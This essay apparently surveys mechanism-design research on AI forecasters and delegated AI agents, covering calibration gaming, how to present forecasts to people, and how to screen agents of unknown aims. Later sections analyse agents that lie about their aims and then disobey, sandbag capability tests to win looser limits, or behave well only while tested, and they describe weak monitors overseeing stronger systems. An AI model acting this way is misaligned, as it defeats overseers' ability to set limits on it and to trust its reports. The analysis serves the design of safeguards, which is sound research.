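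Lin and Chen construct a similar example with three options. They also note that low swap regret may not protect a user who has private information. Their result assumes that the user has none, and earlier work on related games found that an opponent can sometimes exploit privately informed players whose swap regret is low.

### Gaming the calibration measure

Calibration measures can reward dishonesty. Suppose an adviser makes 100 forecasts and the true probabilities are all different, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it reports them honestly, it uses each forecast only once, so the share of events that happened at a forecast of 0.37, for example, is either 0 or 1. The average calibration error is about 0.33. If the adviser says 0.5 every time, about half the events happen and the error is about 0.03, ten times smaller, even though the forecasts are useless. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration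 Measure* (2025) shows that all earlier measures have this flaw, including those designed to treat similar forecasts alike, and proposes one under which honesty is optimal.

An adviser can also improve its calibration record by lying about new cases. Suppose 100 forecasts of 0.6 were followed by 70 successes. If the adviser then forecasts 0.6 for 17 products it knows are bad, the share of successes falls to 70/117, or almost exactly 0.6. Its record improves, but 17 users buy something that doesn't suit them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) finds that, on one standard measure, an honest forecaster's total error can grow with the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster can keep it nearly constant.

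Scoring only a random selection of periods removes the forecaster's incentive to cancel out past errors. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) identifies two incentives to misreport that remain when this fix is applied to U-calibration, a measure meant to protect users whose payoffs the forecaster doesn't know. One comes from sudden jumps in the measure's value, which occur in any reasonable measure with guarantees for decision-makers. It matters only for finely tuned sets of probabilities and largely disappears when those probabilities vary a little at random. The other, an incentive to hedge by exaggerating uncertainty, remains even with that variation.

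Proper scoring rules avoid these problems as long as the forecast doesn't affect the decision or the outcome, because an honest forecast then has the best expected score in each individual case. A designer who wants to reward or train an adviser on its record should therefore use a proper score, and use calibration to check whether users can take the stated probabilities at face value.

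## What to show a human who uses advice imperfectly

Honest, calibrated forecasts can still lead to poor decisions. Users may follow the AI when their own judgement is better (*over-reliance*), override it when its judgement is better (*under-reliance*), or stop gathering their own evidence. A designer who wants users to decide well can change what they see, take some decisions away from them, or pay them to think.

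### A user who discounts the forecast

Suppose an honest adviser in the purchase example gives a forecast of 0.9 to 150 users in 1,000, 0.6 to 160 and 0.1 to the other 690. These forecasts average to the prior of 0.3. A rational user would buy at 0.6 or 0.9. But these users under-react, moving only halfway from the prior to the forecast. A forecast of 0.6 moves them to 0.45, so they decline, and a forecast of 0.9 moves them to 0.6, so they buy. They buy only if the forecast is above 0.7.

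If the adviser shows all three forecasts, 150 users buy. The product suits 135 of them, so the average payoff across all 1,000 users is (135 − 15)/1,000 = 0.12. Suppose the adviser instead merges the two higher forecasts and tells all 310 users in the merged group its share of good matches, 231/310, or about 0.75. The midpoint is now 0.52, so all 310 buy. The average payoff rises to (231 − 79)/1,000 = 0.152, the same as rational users would have got from the full forecasts.

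Merging forecasts helps these users because they handle the extra detail in separate forecasts badly. It could never help a rational user, who would already make the best use of that detail.

### One curve settles the design

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a general method for yes-or-no classification. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and let V(x) be the probability that a human who sees x classifies the case correctly. V is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that a designer who knows V and how often the AI gives each value of x needs no other information about the human's biases, evidence or effort.

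To decide which cases to automate, the designer compares V(x) with max{x, 1 − x}, the accuracy of adopting the AI's more likely answer. People who see 0.57 are right an estimated 64% of the time, compared with 57% for the AI, so a human should decide. At 0.81, people are right 79% of the time and the AI 81%, so the designer should automate. Automating rational users' decisions would gain nothing, because they could always copy the AI and so would never do worse than it.

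What the designer should show in the cases left to humans depends on the shape of V, just as it depended on the shape of the adviser's payoff curve in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. If V is convex, the designer should show every assessment. Merging assessments helps only where the curve rises above a straight line between two of its points. The under-reacting buyers have such a curve, though it plots their payoff instead of accuracy. It is 0 up to x = 0.7, where it jumps to 0.4, and then follows 2x − 1. Among the 310 users with the higher forecasts, separate messages yield an average payoff of 0.39, while the merged message yields 0.49.

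When automation is allowed, the designer replaces V with W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x} and merges assessments to maximize the average of W. As before, the messages must average to the prior and can be no more spread out than the AI's own assessments. The designer can therefore use data on people who saw the full assessments to predict the accuracy of any policy, without testing each one separately.

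### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in two stages, both in 2024. In the first, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, 65% of them true. Participants could search the web and saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and accuracy also improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

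Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but participants did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when its assessment was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The estimated curve was close to convex. The best policy was therefore to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people its exact assessment in the rest.

In the second stage, new participants worked under five policies, including a "stoplight" that showed only one of three values (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81).

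| What participants saw | Cases automated | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact assessment | Below 0.33 or above 0.69 | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Only the average of the remaining cases, 0.57 | Below 0.40 or above 0.67 | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Exact assessment | None | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Stoplight | None | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Only the overall share of true statements | None | 67.3% | 68.9% |

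Showing the AI's assessment raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when humans made every decision. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing its assessment to humans on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. In this task, then, almost all of the gain came from dividing the cases between humans and the AI rather than having them work on the same case.

The same curve gives predictions for newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. The best policy would leave 13.9% of cases to humans, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If humans saw Sol's assessments and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These forecasts assume that people respond to Sol as participants responded to GPT-4o in 2024, but users who have since learned to trust AI more may respond differently.

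### Does the curve depend on the policy?

The method assumes that V(x) stays the same whatever disclosure policy produced x. People who learn that the AI's assessment is exactly 0.7 must be as accurate as people who learn that it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The wording of the message must not affect V(x) either.

This can fail when the human and the AI have the same information and always reach the same assessment. If the AI reports that its assessment is exactly 0.5, the human's assessment is also 0.5, and the human is right half the time. If the AI reports only that its assessment is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, the human can tell which from their own evidence and is always right. In both cases, x is 0.5.

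In the experiment, human and AI assessments were modestly correlated, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The predictions were most clearly wrong for the policy that showed no assessment. Participants did 1.6 points better than predicted under that policy, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. A joint test rejects the first-stage predictions (p = 0.01), but part of the gap arose because the second group performed slightly worse even under the same policy. The test does not reject predictions based on the second group's own curve (p = 0.17).

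The method also did better than the usual alternative, which assumes people are as accurate when they see a signal as they are without AI help. Measured accuracy was 73% for the lowest stoplight value and 78% for the highest. The usual approach predicts 61% and 74%, while the curve had predicted 73% and 79%. The assumption is therefore not exactly true, but its errors were too small to change which policies did best.

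### Why people under-react

People can give an AI too little weight because they distrust it or because they overrate their own evidence. For participants in a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting distrust of the AI by only 0.1. When participants were certain that a statement was true, it was false 16% of the time. By contrast, professional radiologists in a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and others underweighted the AI without being overconfident in themselves. Messages that build trust in the AI would suit the radiologists but do little for the fact-checkers.

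### Two messages instead of a probability

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose showing the user only whether the AI's score is above or below a threshold. They prove that a well-chosen threshold always beats showing the full score if the designer knows the user's own evidence and the user misreads the AI's score. A user with given evidence switches from "no" to "yes" at one score, and a rational person with the same evidence switches at another, so they disagree on the scores in between. Grouping those scores with ones on which they agree can move the user towards the rational choice.

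Designers usually don't know what evidence the user has. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that in this case the best threshold is approximately the score at which a rational person with no other information would change their decision. In the purchase example that score is 0.5, so 0.6 and 0.9 produce the same message and 0.1 produces a different one. Moving the threshold changes both the recommendation in borderline cases and the set of users who follow it. The approximation is good if few users change their behaviour when the threshold moves a little and those who follow the message are similar to the rest.

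They tested the idea on 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience, who approved or denied real past applications. The specialists saw no AI prediction, the AI's full probability of repayment, or only whether that probability was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The theory favoured the 50% threshold. With it, specialists were 6 percentage points more accurate than with no AI and 4 points more accurate than with the full probability. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between decisions made with the full probability and the best possible decisions. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% threshold than with the full probability.

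Among the fact-checkers, by contrast, the stoplight and the full assessment did equally well. The difference probably arose because the loan specialists' own reading of an application added nothing to the AI's score, so their best strategy was to copy it, and a yes-or-no message made copying easier. The fact-checkers could look things up and often knew something the AI didn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong also point out that such overlapping information violates the assumption behind V(x).

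If specialists add nothing, full automation would beat sending them any message, as Agarwal and colleagues observe. Lenders keep people in the decision partly because of legal liability, and coarser signals are most useful under constraints like that. The best signal may also differ from person to person. Men gained nearly four times as much from the AI as women, although both groups did equally well without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing thresholds for each person would add another 2.5 points.

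### When advice stops people looking

Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI rated its probability of being true at 0.5. Across all statements, showing the AI's assessment reduced three measures of effort by 9% to 11%, with little effect on the quality of the fact-checkers' own evidence. Quality fell mainly on statements that the AI rated below 0.25, where the chance that their own evidence pointed to the right answer dropped by 2.7 percentage points. Dell'Acqua (2022) found a stronger reaction in another setting, where more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40% and people made better decisions with a less precise AI.

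Even a fully rational user may investigate less than other people would want. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a user who hears the AI's advice, decides how much more evidence to buy, and then acts. The more an investigation is expected to reduce uncertainty, the more it costs. The user weighs this cost against the quality of the decision, but a patient or employer may care only about the quality.

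With only two states, they prove that advice never worsens a rational user's average decision in this model, whatever the payoffs. The user may investigate less, but the advice makes up for it. With three states this can fail, as in their example of a doctor:

| Patient's condition | Probability | Payoff from treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, treatment helps | 0.3 | +1 |
| Treatment harms | 0.6 | −3 |
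| Severe, treatment helps | 0.1 | +3 |

Not treating has a payoff of 0. Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. The resulting decisions have an average payoff of 0.364, or 0.120 after subtracting the 0.244 cost of investigating.

Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats all of those patients. Among the rest, one third would benefit slightly from treatment and two thirds would be harmed. Finding the ones who would benefit is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor treats none of them. The average value of the decisions is now 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, about 18% less than before, and the loss falls on patients with mild illness. The doctor is nevertheless better off, because she no longer spends effort investigating.

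More accurate advice can also divert attention without ending the investigation. In another of their examples, a reviewer sorts cases into three high-stakes categories and one routine one. The AI's advice makes the routine category more prominent, and the reviewer puts less effort into telling the high-stakes categories apart. This can't happen in their model if all categories matter equally. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits record follow-up tests, searches and record reviews as well as final decisions. An audit of the AI's accuracy alone would miss the problem in the doctor example, because that AI never makes a mistake.

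### Paying people to think

Effort can also make over-reliance rational. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a worker who earns γ for a correct answer, loses β for a wrong one and bears an effort cost λ when solving a problem alone. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the worker with probability P_H, the worker accepts the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

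A worker who earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of answering independently at 1 penny will accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than their own. A bonus of θ = λ/P_H for each correct independent answer removes this bias, where λ is the value of the effort and P_H is the probability that the worker is right. For a worker who is right 80% of the time, the bonus is 1.25 pence.

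One experiment tested bonuses on 180 participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or classified the image themselves. A control group of 60 earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another 60 earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had classified the image themselves. The last 60 earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 pence if they had classified the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

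| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI confidence is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where humans outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but part of the reduction was only apparent, because participants sometimes clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's label to collect the bonus. This was a profitable deviation from what the designer intended. Both bonuses also discouraged people from accepting the AI's answer on images where the AI was better than they were.

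The evidence that the targeted bonus improves accuracy is weak. The overall gain was 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people per group an ordinary test would give a t-statistic of about 0.5, far from significant. Holstein and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.04 after giving more weight to participants with more precise results. The targeted group also finished fewer images. Multiplying completed images by accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. The scheme may suit work where an error is much worse than a delay.

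### Telling users how good the AI is

Users also have to decide which AI system to consult. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market in which 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round, participants could decide alone or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The experimenters expected unaided participants to be right about 55% of the time.

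Some participants saw no information about quality. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. The chance that a randomly chosen system gives the right answer, calculated from these numbers, is as follows.

| Bad systems among the ten | No information | Choosing among high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% |

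With six bad systems, delegating is better than deciding alone only if participants have the score. Without the score, participants delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. They also learned little over the rounds. The score didn't change how often they delegated, but it helped them avoid bad systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

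A further group of 30 received complete information, including each system's data quality, which identified the one good system among nine bad ones. They avoided the bad systems but relied too little on the good one. Although it was right 90% of the time, they delegated only about 58% of decisions to it and lost around 20% compared with always delegating. The experiment fixed prices and sellers' behaviour, so it didn't test whether real sellers would start designing systems to score well on whatever the label measures.

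### Is it paternalistic to show less?

A user who asks for a probability and gets only "above 50%" loses information because someone else decided they couldn't handle it. The designer may also be wrong about what the user needs. Suppose one user in the opening example is rational but would lose 3 from a bad match instead of 1. This user should buy only if the probability of a good match is above 0.75. With full forecasts, they buy when the forecast is 0.9 and gain 0.09 on average. The merged forecast is just under 0.75, so they never buy and gain nothing.

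Merging is also open to abuse. A platform paid on commission could add 23 of the users with a forecast of 0.1 to the merged group, and the stated probability would still be just above 0.7. The under-reacting users would then make 333 purchases instead of 310, and their average payoff would fall from 0.152 to 0.134. The forecasts would still pass a calibration check, as they do under the commission-maximising rule.

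Dreyfuss and Hoong answer that the designer announces the rule in advance, deceives nobody and leaves the final decision to the human. Many users also prefer the simpler message. When offered a choice, over half of their loan specialists chose a yes-or-no signal or no AI over the full probability, and those who chose the yes-or-no signal were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus per case for it. Automation, which gave the best results with the fact-checkers, takes more control from the user than a coarser message does.

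This reply works well for a designer who shares the user's aims, as theirs does, but not for a platform that earns commission. Making the coarse message the default and letting anyone see the full forecast on request would protect the user with more to lose. An auditor could also compare the merged groups with the underlying forecasts and ask why users with forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 were grouped together. Coarser signals helped the loan specialists but not the fact-checkers, so a designer should also have to show that withholding detail improves decisions in the intended setting.

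## Getting honesty and obedience from an AI with unknown aims and abilities

When a designer automates a decision, the AI acts instead of advising, and it may not do what it said it would. Bergemann and colleagues study a designer who knows neither the agent's aims nor its abilities. They define the agent's *type* as the actions it can take, its payoff from each action in each state, its beliefs about the state, and the quality of the signal it will receive.

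The designer first commits to a set of rules. The agent, which knows its own type, then makes a report. The rules map this report to a plan, which recommends an action for each signal the agent might see, and to a set of rewards for actions. A reward of minus infinity stands for a prohibition. The agent then sees its signal, chooses any action it is able to take, and receives its own payoff plus the reward.

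A "report" here is any behaviour that affects how the designer later treats the agent, including its performance on tests, its answers in interviews, and its conduct during training and trial deployments.

Agents can hide abilities they have but can't fake ones they lack. A system that reads Finnish can deliberately fail a Finnish test, but a system that doesn't read Finnish can't pass it. Bergemann and colleagues therefore let a type claim to be another only if it can pass every test the other could pass. Tests don't prevent a system from faking its aims in the same way, since an able system with bad aims can behave well during a test.

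The revelation principle still holds under this restriction. An agent that can pass for another type could already send all of that type's messages under any earlier scheme, so asking directly for its type gives it no new ways to lie. The designer can therefore consider only rules under which the agent does best by reporting its type honestly and then following the plan.

### Lying and then disobeying

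Suppose a user lets an AI agent buy products. Of these products, 30% are good matches for the user, and the agent can tell which ones. The agent is either aligned or biased, and both types have the same abilities. An aligned agent has the user's payoffs. A biased one gains 1 from buying a good match and 2 from buying a bad one, perhaps because sellers pay extra to clear unpopular stock. The designer wants an aligned agent to buy only good matches and a biased one to buy nothing. The designer lets an agent buy if it claims to be aligned, and gives it a reward of 0.3 but doesn't let it buy if it admits to being biased.

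This scheme passes separate tests of honesty and obedience. A biased agent that claimed to be aligned and then bought only good matches would get 0.3, no more than it gets by admitting its bias. After an honest report, neither type gains by disobeying, because the aligned agent doesn't want bad matches and the biased one can't buy. But a biased agent that lies and then buys everything gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7, a double deviation that neither test would detect.

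Raising the reward for confessing to 1.7 doesn't help, because the aligned agent would then claim to be biased. Charging for purchases doesn't help either. The charge can't exceed 1, or the aligned agent would stop buying good matches. At a charge of 1, the biased agent still gets 0.7 by lying, while the aligned agent gets nothing from buying and would falsely confess to bias for 0.7. But if the designer later learns which products suited the user, a fine above 2 on each bad purchase solves the problem.

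### Which behaviour rewards can support

Bergemann and colleagues give a general test, *nested cyclical monotonicity*, for rewards that depend on the report and the action but not on the state. The test has an inner and an outer part.

The inner part concerns obedience after an honest report. With two signals, the agent's own gain from buying instead of declining must be at least as large for a good match as for a bad one. The aligned agent meets this condition because its gain is 1 for a good match and −1 for a bad one. The biased agent's gain is 1 for a good match and 2 for a bad one, so no charge on purchases could make it buy only good matches, and the designer in the example therefore settles for no purchases.

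The outer part concerns honesty. Let G(t, r) be what type t expects after reporting r and then acting as it likes best, leaving out any fixed bonus for the report. With two types, A and B, that can pass for each other, the test is

G(A, A) + G(B, B) ≥ G(A, B) + G(B, A).

Each report appears once on each side, so fixed bonuses cancel, and no choice of bonus can make a failing scheme satisfy the inequality. In the example without a purchase charge, the left side is 0.3 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 1.7. With more signals or types, the same kind of inequality must hold for every cycle in which each signal or type takes the place of the next. A computer can check a given policy quickly with linear programming, though finding the best policy can be much harder.

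Differences in ability make the designer's task easier. Suppose the biased agent can pass a hard test that the aligned one can't. The designer can offer a bonus of 1.7 for passing and then forbid purchases. The biased agent has no reason to hide its bias, and the aligned agent can't collect the bonus. The outer test is satisfied automatically, because there is no cycle of types that can each imitate the next.

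### Hiding ability in tests

The applications use the squared losses from the financial adviser example, but the agent now takes the action itself. The right action θ, say the share of a budget to spend, is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent sees θ, and an agent with bias b wants to spend θ + b. A user acting alone would always choose 1/2 and lose 0.083 on average.

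The designer can set a cap on spending. A tight cap stops the agent from overspending but also prevents it from spending enough when θ is high. If the designer knows the bias b, and b is at most one half, the best cap is 1 − b. With b = 0.25, the user loses 0.063 with no cap and 0.042 with a cap of 0.75.

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming in a test. Here it helps the agent only if a lower score brings a looser cap. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be one of two types. The weaker type can spend at most 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while the more capable type can spend the whole budget and has a bias of 0.4. The designer would like to cap the more capable type at 0.6 and let the weaker one spend its full 0.8, but the more capable type can score low and get 0.8 too.

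| Rule | Weaker agent's cap | Abler agent's cap | User's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer knows the type | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.042 |
| Cap depends on the test, and the abler agent hides | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.049 |
| One cap for everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.047 |

Using the test-based rule is worse than ignoring the test. Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever bias rises with ability, eliciting ability cannot improve on the best common cap.

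The result reverses if more capable agents are less biased. If the two biases are swapped, the best caps are 0.6 for the weaker agent and 0.9 for the more capable one. The more capable agent now wants to show what it can do, and the weaker one can't pass the test for the looser cap, so the designer does as well as if it knew each agent's type. If agents of middling ability are the most biased, the best rule gives a range of types the same cap and relaxes it for the most capable, which can prove their ability and therefore their alignment.

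AI companies already tie deployment to capability tests. Bergemann and colleagues quote the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which require stricter safeguards for more capable models. In their theoretical model, this stricter treatment gives an AI a reason to hide its ability. Bergemann and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI models underperformed after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. The theory is hard to apply because the designer must know in advance whether bias rises or falls with ability, and the two cases call for opposite policies.

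### Better aims or better knowledge of them

In the next application every agent can take any action and pass for any other type, so asking about bias is futile. The designer knows only the average bias m and its variance s². If the possible biases aren't too large, the best rule is a single cap at

1 − √(m² + s²).

Alignment and knowledge of the agent's bias are therefore substitutes when setting permissions. An agent whose bias is known to be exactly 0.3 gets a cap of 0.7, and so does one whose bias is uncertain, with a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

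They are complements in their value to the user. The table gives the average loss under the best cap, both when the bias is exactly at its average and when it is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below it.

| Average bias | Bias uncertain by 0.1 | Bias known exactly | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0549 | 0.0540 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 | 0.0068 |

Removing the uncertainty is worth about seven times as much for the better-aligned agent. That agent gets more freedom, so the user depends more on how the agent will use it.

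For badly aligned agents, a wider spread of possible biases can reduce the user's expected loss. With an average bias of 0.4, the loss is 0.0747 if the bias is certain and 0.0726 if it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. This is because the cap limits the damage when the bias is 0.5, and the agent is more useful when it is 0.3. Bergemann and colleagues call low variance "interpretability", but this comparison is between two training processes, not between knowing and not knowing a given agent's bias. If the designer learned whether this agent's bias was 0.3 or 0.5 and set the cap to match, the expected loss would fall to 0.0687.

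Caps can also change which training process a designer should choose. In one numerical example, a designer who gives the agent full freedom prefers an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11, while a designer who will set a cap prefers an average of about 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20, accepting more uncertainty for a lower average bias.

Limits on an agent's choices can also make it worth using. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when an AI's uncertain mix of alignment, accuracy and reach is good enough to justify delegating to it. If the user must choose between giving an agent full freedom and using no AI, an agent with a bias of 0.4 is not worth using, because the user would lose 0.16 with it and 0.083 alone. A cap of 0.6 reduces the loss with the agent to 0.075, which makes it worth using.

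### Scoring AI systems on reports about each other

When nobody observes the outcome, the designer can use several agents' reports about what they know to check one another.

Suppose a state is good or bad with equal probability. If it is good, two agents both see favourable evidence. If it is bad, one sees favourable evidence and the other unfavourable. The user wants both agents to act when the state is good and neither to act when it is bad, but each agent always prefers to act. An agent that sees favourable evidence assigns a probability of 2/3 to the other having seen favourable evidence too, while an agent that sees unfavourable evidence is certain that the other saw favourable evidence.

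The designer treats each agent's report as a forecast of the other's report and rewards it with a quadratic score. An honest agent expects a score of 5/9 if its evidence is favourable and 1 if it is unfavourable. Lying lowers these to 1/3 and 7/9, a loss of 2/9 in either case. The designer also deducts whatever each agent would gain from the action it recommends and prohibits every other action, so only the score influences the report. The user gets the right pair of actions every time, and the designer never has to see the state.

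Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any behaviour within the agents' abilities if different types hold different beliefs about their peers and the designer can make the score large enough. The score's multiplier must be at least the largest gain from lying divided by the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. In the example, the squared distance is 2/9, so a multiplier of 4.5 would deter a lie worth 1. If the two types put the probability of favourable evidence at 67% and 66%, the squared distance would be 0.0002 and the multiplier would have to be 5,000.

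With a continuum of types, there may be no penalty multiplier large enough to prevent lying. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, points out that a small lie can bring a gain proportional to its size but a penalty proportional only to its square. An agent that gains e from a lie of size e and incurs a penalty of 50e² does best with a lie of 0.01. A larger multiplier makes the lie smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

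Some evidence supports the general idea. Bergemann and colleagues report that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored language models' answers against each other's and trained on the resulting rankings, which recovered most of the accuracy that deceptive training had removed. In that experiment an expert model supplied the forecasts, whereas in the theory the designer must already know what each type believes about the others.

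### Agents with opposite biases

A designer can also make one agent's reward depend on what another does. Suppose two agents both see θ and each takes an action. One has a bias of 0.2 and the other of −0.2. The designer knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not their size or which agent has the positive one. Left alone, each agent misses the target by 0.2.

If both agents also face a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions, they move closer together and in equilibrium choose θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02. The user's total loss falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. A large enough penalty brings both actions as close to θ as the designer wants. Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards that do the same for asymmetric biases, as long as the biases pull in opposite directions and the designer knows the curve that links the two biases.

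The scheme relies heavily on that knowledge. If both agents had a bias of 0.2, they would agree on θ + 0.2 and incur no penalty. If the biases were 0.3 and −0.1, the same penalty would pull them together around θ + 0.1. Agreement between two AI systems is evidence of accuracy only if we know their biases conflict.

### A weak monitor for a strong system

Developers often use a weaker but more trusted model to oversee a stronger one. In Bergemann and colleagues' version, the monitor can't do the task and doesn't see θ, but it learns the strong agent's bias b, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning. The monitor may have its own bias w.

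The designer decides how much power to give the monitor. The designer can let the monitor approve the agent or reject it in favour of a fixed action of 1/2, or let the monitor choose the set of actions the agent may take. The designer can also let the monitor set the agent's rewards, in which case the monitor replaces the agent's bias with its own, w, and the agent chooses θ + w. With w = 0.1, the user's average losses are as follows.

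| What the monitor controls | Strong agent unbiased | Strong agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permissions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Giving the monitor more power helps when the strong agent is biased and does harm when it isn't. If the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%, approval is best. Between 9% and 12%, the designer should let the monitor set permissions, and above 12%, rewards. A more biased monitor should get less power.

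The designer can do better still by limiting which rewards the monitor may choose. Ideally, the monitor reports the agent's bias and the rewards cancel exactly that amount. The monitor in the table would rather report 0.2 than the true 0.3, because the agent would then choose θ + 0.1, the monitor's own favourite. To prevent this, the designer adds a reward for an extreme action, such as 1.8, set so that the agent takes it only if the monitor has understated the agent's bias and θ is high. If the monitor reported 0.2, the agent would then choose 1.8 in 10% of cases, and the monitor's average loss would be 0.056, compared with 0.010 for an honest report. A reward for a second extreme action, at the low end, deters the monitor from overstating the bias.

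Bergemann and colleagues prove that this gives the user the ideal outcome even if the designer knows only a limit on the size of the monitor's bias. But the proof assumes that the monitor reads the strong agent perfectly. An honest monitor whose estimate was 0.02 too low would send the agent to 1.8 in 2% of cases, and the user would lose about 0.013 on average. The user loses less than that when the monitor chooses rewards freely, even with errors of the same size in either direction. A safeguard that works by making a very bad action tempting also seems unwise where that action could be catastrophic.

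### What the results assume

Bergemann and colleagues call their paper preliminary and its examples deliberately stylised, and they report no experiments of their own. Some of the paper's assumptions are more doubtful than others.

Several results need rewards that are free and unlimited, such as the multiplier of 5,000. A developer can meet this requirement in training by setting the reward to any number. But a deployed model with fixed weights receives no such reward, and promising one affects its behaviour only if its existing aims include getting it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) instead assumes a designer who has a scoring rule and a threshold for granting approval but cannot make payments, so the agent's preference for autonomy can conflict with calibrated reporting.

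Rewards must also track what people value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract would specify what to do in every circumstance, but real contracts leave gaps, which people fill using shared norms and institutions outside the contract. An AI agent has only the reward as written unless its developers find a way to supply the rest. Bergemann and colleagues accept this point and show that the outcome depends on what the designer can measure. A designer who can measure both actions and states exactly can get the ideal outcome, while one who measures neither can't influence behaviour at all.

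Commitments to AI agents are harder to sustain than commitments to employees. The biased shopping agent confesses because it expects a reward of 1.7. Once it has confessed, its developer would rather retrain it and withhold the reward, and an agent that foresaw this would stay silent. Unstable preferences cause a different problem. An agent whose aims shift with the wording of a prompt could report its aims honestly in a test and later act as another type without having lied.

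The theory for several agents also lets them hold beliefs about beliefs, and so on without limit, which may assume more reasoning ability than present systems have. Bergemann and colleagues treat this as a benchmark for future systems. They show that good behaviour can be an equilibrium, but in general they don't rule out worse equilibria in which the agents collude.

### Screening without rewards

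Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, drop rewards and permissions. Their designer can only test an agent and then decide whether to deploy it. In deployment, the user gains G from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. A misaligned agent loses 1 from the good action and gains R from the bad one. Everyone gets 0 if the designer doesn't deploy the agent.

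If the agent can tell a test from the real task, testing is worthless, because a misaligned agent passes every test and then misbehaves. Chen and colleagues suppose instead that the agent can't tell them apart and remembers nothing of earlier rounds. It must then behave well with the same probability g every time. If the designer deploys only agents that pass all N tests, a misaligned agent's expected payoff is

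gᴺ × [R(1 − g) − g],

which is highest at g = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(1 + R)]. With R = 1 and one test, the agent behaves well 25% of the time and so has a 25% chance of deployment. With ten tests it behaves well 45% of the time, but it passes all ten only about once in 2,700 attempts. More tests make screening as accurate as the designer likes.

Sometimes the designer can do better by deploying misaligned agents and constraining their behavior. If R = 4, a misaligned agent values deployment enough to accept behaving well up to 80% of the time. With G = 1, the user would then gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from it on average. The user can gain from a misaligned agent whenever R is greater than 1/G, but deploying one requires a more lenient deployment rule.

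Of the two strategies, screening works even if the designer can't commit to a deployment rule, but getting the most out of misaligned agents requires commitment. If the agent remembers earlier rounds, the designer can vary the number of tests at random so that the agent can't be sure when it is being tested. This also requires commitment, because the designer must sometimes deploy an agent blindly.

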